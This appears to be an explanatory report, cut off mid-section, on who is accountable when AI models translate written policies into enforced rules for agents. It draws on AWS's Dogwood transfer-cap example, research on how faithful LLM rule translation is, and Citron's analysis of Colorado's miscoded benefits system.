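# Who is accountable when a machine translates an instruction into an enforceable rule?

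## From a written instruction to an enforced rule

Most organisations run on rules written for people, such as refund policies, safety manuals and regulations. Software can apply these rules only after someone restates them in a formal language, which requires settling points that the original wording left open. Engineers used to do this work. AI models now do some of it, and it is often unclear who is accountable for the choices hidden in the formal version.

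In this report, an instruction is a rule that people write in ordinary language. An enforceable rule is a formal version of the instruction that a system applies automatically by blocking or permitting actions. Translation is the step that turns the instruction into the enforceable rule, whether a person or a machine performs it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that turns written instructions into enforced rules for AI agents, which are AI models that act by calling software tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can write their controls in plain language, and the service converts them into Cedar, AWS's formal language for access rules. In August 2026 AWS added a second language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on what an agent did earlier.

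### The transfer cap

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses a hypothetical retail bank as its running example. The bank's agent verifies callers, issues refunds and moves money between a customer's own accounts. The compliance team keeps its controls in a written document. One control requires the system to block a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000.

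From that sentence the service generated a rule that adds up every transfer the agent requested in the past 12 hours and refuses the current one if the sum is above $50,000. The sum includes the request under decision, as AWS's *Temporal policies*, a page of the product documentation, explains. It also includes requests that the system refused. Nothing in the compliance team's sentence calls for that. "Transferred" could just as well mean money that actually moved, which is arguably the more natural meaning. Suppose a customer asks for three transfers in one afternoon:

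| Transfer requested | Total if attempts count | Outcome | Total if only completed transfers count, plus this one | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30,000 | goes through | $30,000 | goes through |
| $25,000 | $55,000 | refused | $55,000 | refused |
| $5,000 | $60,000 | refused | $35,000 | goes through |

The two readings give different results at the last line. Only $35,000 would have moved, well under the cap, but the total still includes the refused $25,000. Even a one-dollar transfer would fail. The customer has to wait until the original $30,000 is more than 12 hours old, and every retry in the meantime adds to the total.

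AWS acknowledges in its post that the document doesn't settle whether the cap applies to attempted or completed transfers. It calls counting attempts "the safer reading for a cap" and advises customers to write down which one they mean. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells the argument for this reading with a smaller cap. Agents can issue several calls at once. If three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap, a rule that adds up only completed transfers lets all three through, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requests stops the third. Counting attempts therefore keeps the bank from exceeding the cap, but sometimes refuses customers who are within it. A sensible compliance officer could choose either rule, but in the example no compliance officer made the choice.

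The translation also settled which transfers count toward the cap. AWS limits the history that a Dogwood rule can use to one session, meaning one sequence of calls under a single identifier, and the count restarts at zero with each new session. An agent could therefore move $50,000 in one session and another $50,000 in the next, all within 12 hours. The compliance team's sentence makes no exception for new sessions, so the enforced cap is looser than the text in this respect, although it is stricter in another.

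### The stages and the parties

The specification pipeline leads from the compliance team's sentence to the refused $5,000 in five stages: instruction, translation, checking, approval and enforcement.

The compliance team is the rule owner, the body with authority over the instruction. AWS is the model provider, the company that supplies the AI model doing the translation. Its service splits the document into individual rules, sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express, and has the model write the rest in Dogwood.

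Dogwood's compiler checks only that a generated rule is well formed and that every name in it matches a real tool or field, so both versions of the transfer cap would pass. According to AWS, the judgment of whether the rule means what its author intended "stays with the person who owns the document".

The approver, who signs off a translated rule before the system enforces it, has to make that judgment. Here that is presumably someone at the bank, with the original sentence and the Dogwood code side by side. In its reference page for *StartPolicyGeneration*, the command that generates Cedar rules, AWS recommends reviewing the drafts and testing them in log-only mode, in which the system records what it would have decided without blocking anything. Dogwood rules can run in that mode too. Log-only testing is good practice, but it would probably miss the problem with the transfer cap. Because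 nothing is blocked, the $25,000 transfer goes through and the completed total is $55,000, so refusing the next $5,000 looks correct on either reading. The two readings produce different results only once the rule is enforced, or if a transfer fails for another reason during the trial.

A policy engine outside the agent automatically compares each call with the rules and allows or refuses it. The agent cannot override the decision. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the enforced rule into use. The customer is the affected person and had no part in the earlier stages.

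### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the $5,000 was meant to cover a rent payment that evening, and the payment bounced. The question of who is responsible has several answers, because "responsible" can mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the widest kind. It means being a cause of the outcome, and an outcome can have many causes. Porter and colleagues suggest that something counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The compliance team's loose wording, the model's reading of it and the approver's signature all pass this test, because the rent would have been paid if any of them had been different. An AI system can be a cause in this sense as easily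 as a person can.

Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. The compliance team must keep the document clear, and the approver must read what comes back. On this scheme, a model can have tasks but not duties. It has no legal duties because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and no moral duties because it is not a voluntary actor and cannot choose to do otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be achievable for whoever holds it, so it is fair to ask whether a compliance officer can vet formulas in temporal logic.

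Blame requires more. (Porter and colleagues call it "moral accountability", which is easy to confuse with accountability in the sense used below.) A person deserves blame if they were a cause of the harm, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of ordinary care. An approver who was never told the difference between requests and completed transfers may well not have foreseen the result. The blame might then belong to the manager who handed over the task without training, or to no one. Porter and colleagues warn that observers tend to blame the nearest human anyway, because that person's failure to step in is the easiest thing to see.

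Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Definitions vary, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. Under most definitions, one party gives an account, and the other questions it and then reaches a verdict, perhaps with a sanction or a demand for repair. At the bank, the head of compliance, even if blameless, might have to explain to the board why customers under the cap cannot move their money. Customers can also demand an explanation, but if they cannot impose consequences, they have what one author in the survey regards as a soft form of accountability.

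Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The bank is the obvious candidate, since the customer's contract is with the bank. Liability depends on harm having occurred. If the customer had waited until the next morning without loss, there would probably be nothing to compensate, but the head of compliance would still owe an explanation. The liable party also need not have caused the harm. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can bear vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. The standard example is an employer who answers for an employee's wrongdoing.

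When a rent payment bounces in this way, the model's interpretation of the instruction is one of the causes. The compliance team is responsible because of its role, its head has to account for what happened, and the bank may have to pay. Possibly nobody is to blame, and some philosophers think the use of AI makes this outcome common.

### When a model replaces the engineer

Software developers have long used automatic translators. A compiler turns a program that a person wrote into machine instructions, which hardly anyone reads. A language model can look like another compiler, with English as the source language.

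The comparison with a compiler fails because a programming language has a defined meaning. If a compiler's output departs from that meaning, anyone can prove that the compiler has a bug by pointing to the definition. The bank's sentence has no definition that settles "transferred", so nobody can prove that the model got it wrong. AWS accurately writes in its documentation that the authoring tool "interprets what the user intends". *I still care about the code* (2025), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues more bluntly that language models are "inferrers", whereas a compiler takes structured input and gives repeatable, predictable output.

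It matters to the bank whether the service translates the same text the same way each time. Once someone has approved the transfer cap, the policy engine applies the same code every time. But if the compliance team edits an unrelated paragraph and runs the document through the service again, the new code for the cap might count completed transfers instead. Both versions compile, so the checking stage would not flag the change. Unless someone compares the new code with the old, customers would find that the limit works differently from last week.

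AWS does not trust models very far either. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* assumes that the decisions of the model inside an agent are unpredictable, and calls natural language "too ambiguous" for security-critical infrastructure. Yet AgentCore's Policy product uses a model to translate natural language into rules. AWS addresses this by checking the output with a deterministic tool. For Cedar, that tool is fairly strong. It turns each rule into a mathematical formula and can show that a rule permits everything, permits nothing or contains conditions that can never hold. But InfoQ reports that this analysis does not work on rules with conditions about the past. Dogwood exists to express such conditions, and the transfer cap depends on one. Even if the analysis did work on them, it would not flag a cap that counts attempts, because that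 rule is logically coherent.

An engineer who received the compliance team's sentence might have asked whether failed transfers count. If a customer complained months later, the bank could ask the engineer why the rule worked as it did, and could retrain or discipline an engineer who had been careless. When a model translates the sentence, no one asks the compliance team that question. Someone can prompt the model for its reasons later, but the answer is newly generated text, and sanctions have no effect on the model. AWS describes two outputs from its service, the rules it translated and the rules it set aside as untranslatable, but neither lists the places where the model had to guess. In the AWS post, Amazon's staff, not the service, pointed out that the instruction left open whether failed attempts count.

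### Engineers misread rules too

The old arrangement did not work well. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave fifteen small teams a short excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, about debts that survive bankruptcy, and asked each to write a program that would tell people whether the excerpt applied to them. Nine teams had only programmers, and the other six paired a programmer with an upper-level law student. Courts agree that each type of debt in the excerpt needs separate treatment, but thirteen of the fifteen programs got this wrong, and several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school.

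Adding a lawyer did not clearly help. One in six mixed teams succeeded, compared with one in nine of the others, but a sample this small could easily have missed a modest benefit. The law students mostly understood the statute, and the errors arose when they conveyed their understanding as an outline or a flowchart. Participants did not recognise the mistakes in their own programs. They were students with a few hours for the task, and Escher and colleagues caution against extending the result to well-funded commercial teams.

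Human translators also disagree with one another. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the same record of an hour-long drive. Some programs issued no tickets, and at least one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Much of the difference depended on whether an unbroken run of fast readings was treated as one offence or many, a question similar to whether a refused transfer counts as a transfer.

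AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) also contains two rules that do not match the controls they are meant to enforce. The controls are for an imaginary private bank. One caps the total value of trades in a session at $60,000, but its printed rule adds up amounts from requests to look up a market price and ignores the trades. Another withdraws the agent's power to trade after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but its rule does the reverse, granting that power unless there has been contact in the last 15 minutes. The three Amazon employees who signed the post do not state whether a person or a model wrote the rules.

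## How models translate rules and where the meaning changes

Amazon's service for writing Dogwood rules starts with the policy document and a schema that lists the agent's tools and the values each tool accepts and returns. AWS describes four steps after that, and says only the last involves no judgment.

The service first splits the document into single rules, because people often put several requirements in one clause. For instance, one of the bank's controls allows refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500.

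It then works out which rules Dogwood can express and sets the others aside. AWS gives an example of each common reason for setting a rule aside. An instruction to "exercise sound professional judgment" doesn't specify an action that a policy engine could allow or refuse. An instruction to redact a Social Security number before storing a note would require the engine to change the note, but the engine can only permit or deny. A ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays fails because Dogwood can't look up the day of the week. A limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions fails because the engine handles one session at a time.

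This sorting comes before translation so that a rule Dogwood can't express doesn't turn into code that compiles but enforces something else. But the sorting depends on how explicit the wording is. The ten-transfer limit mentions sessions, so the bank gets a warning and can look for another control. The $50,000 transfer cap doesn't mention sessions, so it was translated into a cap that restarts with every session.

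For the remaining rules, a model writes Dogwood code and the compiler checks it. If the compiler rejects a rule, the service returns the error messages to the model, which tries again a limited number of times.

### What the automatic checks prove

The compiler checks only form and names, so it would catch a rule about a tool called "send_money" if the bank's agent has no such tool, but it would miss a rule about the wrong tool that does exist. The private bank's trading cap had this kind of error, because it added up price look-ups instead of trades.

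Cedar rules also go through mathematical analysis, which InfoQ notes depends on Cedar judging each request without regard to earlier ones. AWS gives several examples. One refund rule can never allow a refund because its author wrote "and" instead of "or", requiring the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. A discount rule applies to every order because it covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items. The analysis also finds conflicts between rules. If one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, the prohibition wins, and gold customers get none of the refunds the first rule was meant to allow.

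The same tool can compare two versions of a rule set. In AWS's example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive" because, although the edit adds a condition, it allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused. An organisation that ran its document through the service twice could use this comparison to check whether any Cedar rule had become looser or stricter, but it would still have to work out which version matched the document.

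Anyone can find all of these faults in the code without the original sentence. But a refund limit mistranslated as $25,000 instead of $2,500 is valid, consistent and satisfiable, so it passes every check. AWS states that returning the analysis results to the model significantly improves the rules' accuracy, but gives no figures.

Some pipelines try to check meaning. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which also translates into Cedar, uses a language model to score the code against a rubric for whether it reflects the spirit of the original instructions. Unlike the compiler's result, which is certain, this score is an estimate. The experiments below give some idea of how good such estimates are.

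### Coverage and faithfulness

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests for a translation. Coverage means that every requirement in the instruction appears in the enforced rules. Faithfulness means that the instruction justifies every enforced rule.

A translation can be faithful to a document without covering all of it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a document contains ten requirements. If the model translates nine correctly and omits the tenth, the translation is faithful but incomplete. If it translates all ten and adds a rule that isn't in the document, coverage is complete but the translation is not faithful.

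Coverage is easier to check than faithfulness. A pipeline can number the requirements and make the model tag each rule with the number of the requirement it implements, so an unused number reveals an omission. The tag is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a rule can cite the right requirement and still misstate it.

Instructions often have no settled meaning, though both tests assume they do. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines places where a written policy doesn't cover a case or contradicts itself, so that a competent agent could justify more than one action. In one airline example, agents disagree about whether a customer can make a flight changeable by upgrading the cabin first. A translator has to choose an answer, and it would be unfair to call either choice a mistake. Benchmarks that accept only one answer mark the other wrong, which makes some translators and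 agents look worse than they are.

### Kinds of error

Some translations are wrong under any reading of the instruction, such as those that omit a condition and make a permission too broad. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes models that turn "the assigned nurse" into a check that the user is a nurse, which gives every nurse access meant only for the assigned nurse.

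When a translation adds a condition, it shuts out people the instruction allows. In Palumbo and colleagues' experiment with an airline, some translations blocked cancellations unless the customer gave an acceptable reason, although the airline required a reason only from customers relying on travel insurance.

A rule can also have the right number in the wrong unit. The bank's $2,500 refund limit became a condition that the amount must be at most 2500, in whatever unit the refund tool uses. If the tool counts in cents, the limit is $25. AWS points out that the document and the tool need to use the same unit. An approver can't find this error by comparing the sentence with the code, because the numbers match, so the approver has to know which unit the tool uses.

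The issue in the transfer cap is confusing an attempt with an outcome, which can do more damage when one step has to come before another. The bank forbids a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account in the past 15 minutes. The service correctly translated this as requiring a completed verification with a positive result. If the rule had required only a request to verify, a caller who failed the identity check could have moved the money. AWS advises that caps and rate limits usually concern attempts, while prerequisites usually concern outcomes.

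Finally, a requirement can disappear without warning. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that a model asked to translate a prohibition often leaves it out and writes only a default that refuses whatever no other rule allows. The code compiles, and on its own it refuses the action. But if another rule grants a broader permission that includes the action, the code will allow it.

A later step in the pipeline can lose meaning that the model captured. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated requirements into the format of the Policy Machine, an access-control system from the US standards agency NIST. The format can't represent conditions. The model recorded conditions such as "after registration closes", but the final export, which uses no model, turned them into comments that the Policy Machine ignores,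 so 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) gave more access than the text allowed. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving conditional permissions out of the export and having the application check them, much as Amazon's service sets aside what Dogwood can't express.

### Five translations of one airline policy

Palumbo and colleagues tested how much the results vary when a model translates the same text several times. They had a model translate an airline's customer-service policy into Datalog, a logic language. A monitor then enforced the rules on an AI agent that dealt with simulated customers. They do not name the translating model in their account of this experiment.

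Their pipeline has more safeguards than Amazon's. It splits the policy into numbered requirements and checks that every requirement has a rule and every rule a requirement. A model then describes each rule in plain English without access to the original text, which makes it harder for the model to read the intended meaning into ambiguous code. The pipeline compares this description with the requirement. It also checks assumptions about the surrounding system, such as which messages come from the customer, because a rule with a wrong assumption may never apply, without producing an error message.

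The last safeguard compares the Datalog rules' decisions with those of a model acting as judge. The pipeline records the agent working with no rules in force and picks out each moment when the monitor would have had to allow or refuse an action. The judge reads the written policy and the conversation so far, then decides whether the action complies. The pipeline revises the rules until they match the judge's decision at every one of these moments, except where the judge turns out to be wrong.

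Palumbo and colleagues ran this process five times, using recordings from ten tasks. They then enforced each translation on three different tasks, with five attempts at each, and did the same with a policy they had written by hand. The score is the average reward over the 15 attempts, which here equals the share that succeeded.

| Policy | Task 8 | Task 43 | Task 47 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
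| Translation 1 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0.933 |
| Translation 2 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |
| Translation 3 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |
| Translation 4 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 0.867 |
| Translation 5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0.667 |
| Hand-written policy | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |

The five translations averaged 0.893. Another five, from an earlier version of the pipeline, averaged 0.853, and the worst of them scored 0.533. Only three of the ten matched the hand-written policy, although all ten had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision.

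Seven of the eight failures in the table occurred on Task 43, and in each of them the monitor blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main cause was a misplaced condition. Under the airline's policy, a customer can qualify for a cancellation in several ways. One way is to have travel insurance, and only then does the customer's reason matter, because the insurance covers some reasons and not others. The hand-written policy has roughly this form:

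> Allow the cancellation if the customer qualifies in another way, or has insurance and a covered reason.

The faulty translation amounts to this:

> Allow the cancellation only if the customer has a covered reason, and also either has insurance or qualifies in another way.

The parts are the same, so a check that every requirement has a matching rule would find nothing missing. The only change is the position of the reason, which used to matter on one route and is now required on all of them.

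Both the hand-written policy and the translations contain code that tries to recognise a customer's reason from the conversation. Task 43 exposed the fault because this code failed, in both, to recognise the phrase that came up. The failure made no difference under the hand-written policy, because the cancellation didn't depend on the reason, but it was enough to block the customer under the faulty translation. The translations had also added a requirement that the customer's most recent message confirm the cancellation, and this accounted for some of the blocked attempts.

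The judge missed the misplaced condition because the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which it ruled broke the policy. In one, the agent hadn't verified eligibility, and in the other two, the customer hadn't confirmed. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's rulings in all three cases. To expose an overly strict rule, the recordings needed at least one cancellation that the airline should have allowed. A human judge with the same three cases would probably have missed the fault too.

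The judge also used the same underlying model as the translator, which Palumbo and colleagues list as a separate limitation. If the model misreads a requirement in the same way in both roles, the two will agree and the pipeline will report no problem. Nothing in their analysis suggests that this happened with the cancellations, but the possibility is a reason to distrust the agreement in general. They don't explain why the plain-English descriptions failed to reveal the misplaced condition. An explanation would have been useful because that check didn't depend on the recordings.

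The test has only three tasks, and it is better at revealing rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. A rule that blocks a legitimate cancellation makes the task fail, but a rule that permits a forbidden action lowers the score only if the agent tries that action and the scoring detects it. Even the translations that scored 1.000 could therefore contain rules that are too loose.

### Tests that share the translator's reading

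If recordings contain too few useful cases, a pipeline can generate its own. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) takes this approach. Two Apple researchers published it in March, six months before their paper on structured decomposition. Their tool translates access rules into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. A model extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, any condition and any purpose from each sentence. It then writes the code from these elements and generates tests for it, including positive tests, which are requests the rule should allow, and negative tests, which are requests it should refuse.

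The researchers started with 485 access-control statements. The tool accepted 389 of them as clear enough to translate, and 371 of the resulting rules (95.3%) compiled. Of those 371, 82.2% passed their positive test and 98.9% passed their negative test. The paper does not name the model.

The negative result is weaker than it sounds, since a rule that refuses everything would pass every negative test. The positive result is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how the tests were made. When the researchers generated the tests with fixed rules instead of a model, the pass rate fell from 82.2% to 62.1%. They attribute most of the positive failures to poor tests rather than faulty code. They may be right, but in that case the pass rate depends as much on the quality of the tests as on the quality of the translations.

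A deeper problem is that the tests come from the same six elements as the code. If the model reads "the assigned nurse" and extracts only "nurse", the code will admit any nurse, and the positive test will confirm that a nurse gets in. The tests can show only that the code matches the model's reading of the sentence, not that the reading is correct. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise the risk of "correlated errors" and plan to separate the two tasks, perhaps by using different models.

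Their September paper compares an improved version of the tool with a single prompt that asks for Rego code. Both used Anthropic's Claude, though the paper doesn't give the version. The tool produced a rule that compiled and passed a style check and both tests for 50.3% of the 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt.

Most of that gap comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no code. It produced code for only 77 statements. On those 77, the tool succeeded 90.9% of the time and the single prompt 74.0%, which is a better guide to translation quality. The tool itself rejected 166 of the 372 statements for lack of a clear subject, action or resource, even though the dataset's annotations listed all three for each. But it flagged the rejected statements, so someone could deal with them by hand.

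The improved tool also checks the original sentence for a few phrases that signal a required condition. For example, if the sentence contains "their own records" and the code doesn't compare the user with the owner of the record, the tool sends an error back to the model. In the 77 shared cases, the tool included the necessary condition in all five rules about ownership, compared with two of five for the single prompt. For conditions about status, such as "pending", the figures were nine of nine and five of nine. These samples are very small, but this kind of check avoids the problem of shared misreadings, at least for phrases that someone thought of in advance.

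### Comparing each rule with its sentence

Habib and colleagues, writing in November 2026, went further and compared every rule with its source. In their system, the model fills in a form instead of writing code. The form states who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition, and an ordinary program turns it into access rules. A fixed template then turns each rule back into an English sentence, and a model decides whether the original sentence states that rule. Five simple checks, which use no model, look for common mistakes.

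They tested the system on 714 sentences from public software requirements documents, including those for a health-records system and a university course-registration system. The model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single local server. They marked the translations themselves, blind and with help from a language model, and judged 95.7% faithful to the original sentence, allowing for minor problems such as a name that is slightly too general. They found no problems in 77.0% of the translations.

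With an earlier system, the same group had planted 120 errors in correct rules, each of which widened a permission, for example from a patient's medical identifier to the patient's whole record. The structural checks, which examine the form of the rules, found just 11 of these errors, or 9.2%. The new system made 31 real errors in the 714 sentences. Its comparison with the source, together with the five simple checks, flagged about a tenth of all sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

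The same model did both the translating and the judging here too, but the result is only weak evidence that sharing a model is harmless. In 18 of the 31 errors, the model had recorded a permission or duty as a fact about the system, such as that a list belongs to it, and two of the five simple checks look for exactly this mistake. We can therefore infer little from the total of 26 about how well a model spots its own misreadings. The result does show the advantage of comparing a rule directly with its sentence, which can reveal an error even if no recorded case triggers it.

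However, checking one sentence at a time can miss errors in how requirements fit together. The airline's cancellation rule combined several requirements incorrectly, but each piece might have looked acceptable beside its own sentence.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as correct. Only 44.5% of the translations exactly matched the rules a human annotator wrote for the same sentences. Many differences are trivial, such as "appointment_detail" for "appointment_details". Others involve interpretation, such as whether "the system displays the list" imposes a duty on the system. Two human annotators sometimes disagreed about what type of rule a sentence contained.

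### Do newer models translate more faithfully?

The most direct evidence comes from programming, where a specification is a formal statement of what a program must do and a verifier checks whether the program complies. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave models a written requirement together with a program and asked for a specification. The 1,403 programs came from programming contests, and 903 of them were wrong, but the models weren't told which. The wrong programs help test whether a specification is faithful to the requirement, because they should fail verification if it is.

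They tested GPT-5.5, the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, all with their reasoning modes switched off. The results for the 903 wrong programs were as follows:

| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Specifications classed as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 56.8% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, wrote far more valid specifications than the other models, but hardly more faithful ones. The faithfulness comparison is uncertain because GPT-5.5 tended to write complicated specifications, and the automatic method couldn't classify 303 of them. If all 303 were faithful, its score would be about 60%, but a human check suggests the true score is much lower. People examined 50 specifications from each model and judged 15 of GPT-5.5's to be faithful, compared with 14 of GPT-5.4-mini's and 12 of DeepSeek-v4-pro's.

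Feeding errors back to the model, as Amazon's service does, also improved syntax more than faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had the model first work out the requirement, then revise its specification over several rounds using the verifier's messages and feedback from a model acting as judge. For GPT-5.5, the share of specifications with valid syntax rose from 80.5% to 93.7%, but the share classed as faithful rose only from 26.0% to 27.8%. The faithful share rose more for the other two models, and the average across all three went from about 25% to 29.5%.

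The study also found that giving a model existing code as a guide can mislead it. In 33 cases GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the faulty program satisfied, and in 27 of those the specification followed the program's behaviour instead of the written requirement. An organisation that gives a model its old software along with its policy document may have the same problem. The comparison with organisational rules is limited, though. Contest problems are usually more precise than a refund policy, but their specifications involve loops and memory, which access rules don't.

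An earlier study shows how hard it is to measure progress here. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 or earlier on 164 programming tasks. Scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. To count as a success, a specification had to accept all the correct examples, and a model had to prove that it did. Even for specifications written by human experts, the best model proved this for only 50 of the 164 tasks (30.49%). Gemini's score is close to that, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than any fault in the specification.

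A better model does seem to help with access rules. When Habib and colleagues had models write the rules directly, Qwen3.8-27B was faithful on 89.5% of sentences and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model, on 80.1%. With the form and the fixed conversion program, the figures rose to 95.7% and 91.7%. The weaker model with the form and program did slightly better than the stronger model without them.

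None of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and several didn't identify their model precisely, so the error rates of the newest systems are unknown. They are probably lower for mistakes such as the misplaced cancellation reason, where the text determines the correct translation. When a sentence is ambiguous, even a better model can't determine the correct meaning from the sentence alone. It could flag the ambiguity for the rule owner, but none of these experiments measured how often models do that.

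## Is translating a rule the same as making one?

Whether a refused transfer counts toward a cap determines which of the bank's customers can move their money, even though it looks like a technical detail. In government, similar choices determine who receives food or medical care, and the public often has a right to comment before an agency makes them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that programmers were making such choices for US benefits agencies without anyone's authority.

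### Citron's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Code decides cases. If the software refuses a claim, the claimant gets nothing, whatever the written regulation provides.
2. Programmers alter rules when they turn them into code.
3. The public cannot see the altered rule or contest it.

Citron concludes that programmers hold a rule-making power that nobody gave them.

When a US agency decides one person's case, that person is normally entitled to notice and often a hearing. When an agency makes a rule for thousands of people, it can't hear each of them, so it normally asks the public to comment on a draft. Both protections can fail when a rule is coded wrongly. The public never sees a draft, and a hearing officer is likely to assume that the computer applied the right rule to the claimant's facts.

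### Colorado's benefits system

Colorado launched its Benefits Management System in September 2004, after a pilot of only 20 days in a few counties. The system handled Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes), food stamps and welfare payments. State programmers wrote the policy into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. By April 2007 the tables had contained more than 900 incorrect rules, according to Citron, who worked from the state's own notes on its corrections. They included these:

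| Programme | What the system did | What the law provided |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Refused patients with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets were above a limit | No such limit |
| Medicaid | Refused pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition |
| Food stamps | Cut off people with past drug problems | A drug conviction disqualified someone only if the court found misuse of food stamps |
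| Food stamps | Rejected phone bills as a household expense | Phone bills counted |
| Food stamps | Paid college students who worked too few hours | Students had to work 20 hours a week |

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications they sampled and in 41% of the Medicaid cases. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months.

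Mistranslated rules caused many, but not all, of these errors. Caseworkers also entered wrong facts, and the system sent faulty notices. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a claimant who lost benefits couldn't easily find out which kind of mistake had caused the loss.

### How well the premises hold

One objection to the first premise is that caseworkers, not code, decided cases in Colorado, because they reviewed the system's results and issued the final decisions. Citron replies that people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. That is probably part of the explanation, but many caseworkers clearly noticed the errors. They entered fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system. The software controls the outcome if caseworkers have to enter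 false data to follow the law, even when nobody trusts it.

In 2005, Florida's online application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Caseworkers couldn't override the form, because it was the only way to apply.

Rules do change on the way into code, as the second premise says, but programmers aren't always the ones who change them. According to Citron, programmers might do so because they seldom know the policy well and prefer yes-or-no questions. Food stamp law, for instance, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that led to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. But front-line officials also develop unofficial practices when a policy is unclear, and a programmer may faithfully code one of those.

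Colorado's system required caseworkers to record whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", although neither federal nor state policy called for this. Citron requested the decision tables and the programmers' notes under freedom of information law but received only the list of corrections. She couldn't establish whether a programmer or an official had come up with the question, so it was unclear who was responsible for it.

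That list also complicates the third premise, because an outsider used it to document hundreds of faults. The code itself was harder to get. Texas refused to release the data model of its benefits system, and the state's attorney general agreed that disclosure would reveal confidential client information. Citron objects that the parts of a program that contain policy don't contain clients' records. Access has not improved much since. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), a report by two Georgetown University research teams, found that no US government agency made its eligibility code open source.

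However, publicity alone wouldn't have been enough. A Denver newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients' Medicaid in May 2005, but the state didn't correct the rule until March 2007.

Contesting a coded rule at a hearing is also expensive, because the claimant may need an expert to explain the software. Courts decide how much procedure a claimant is due by weighing its cost against the interest at stake and the risk of error. One person's food stamps will rarely justify paying for an expert. Citron argues that courts should also count the benefit to later claimants, since a correction to the code applies to all of them.

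The conclusion goes too far in describing the power as the programmers' own. State employees wrote Colorado's decision tables, and the state put the results into force. More accurately, the agency changed its rules without knowing it. Many of the changes were also beyond the agency's power. Even a year of public consultation would not have allowed Colorado to deny Medicaid to pregnant women in breach of federal law. Citron accepts that an agency should simply correct such mistakes, and would reserve public rule-making for cases where a translator's interpretation amounts to new policy.

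### Copying, interpreting and adding

Translators do at least three things to a rule, and the federal definition of homelessness for food stamps can illustrate all of them. It covers people staying temporarily in someone else's home for no more than 90 days.

Writing the number 90 into the code is clerical. It requires care but no authority, and anyone can check it against the text.

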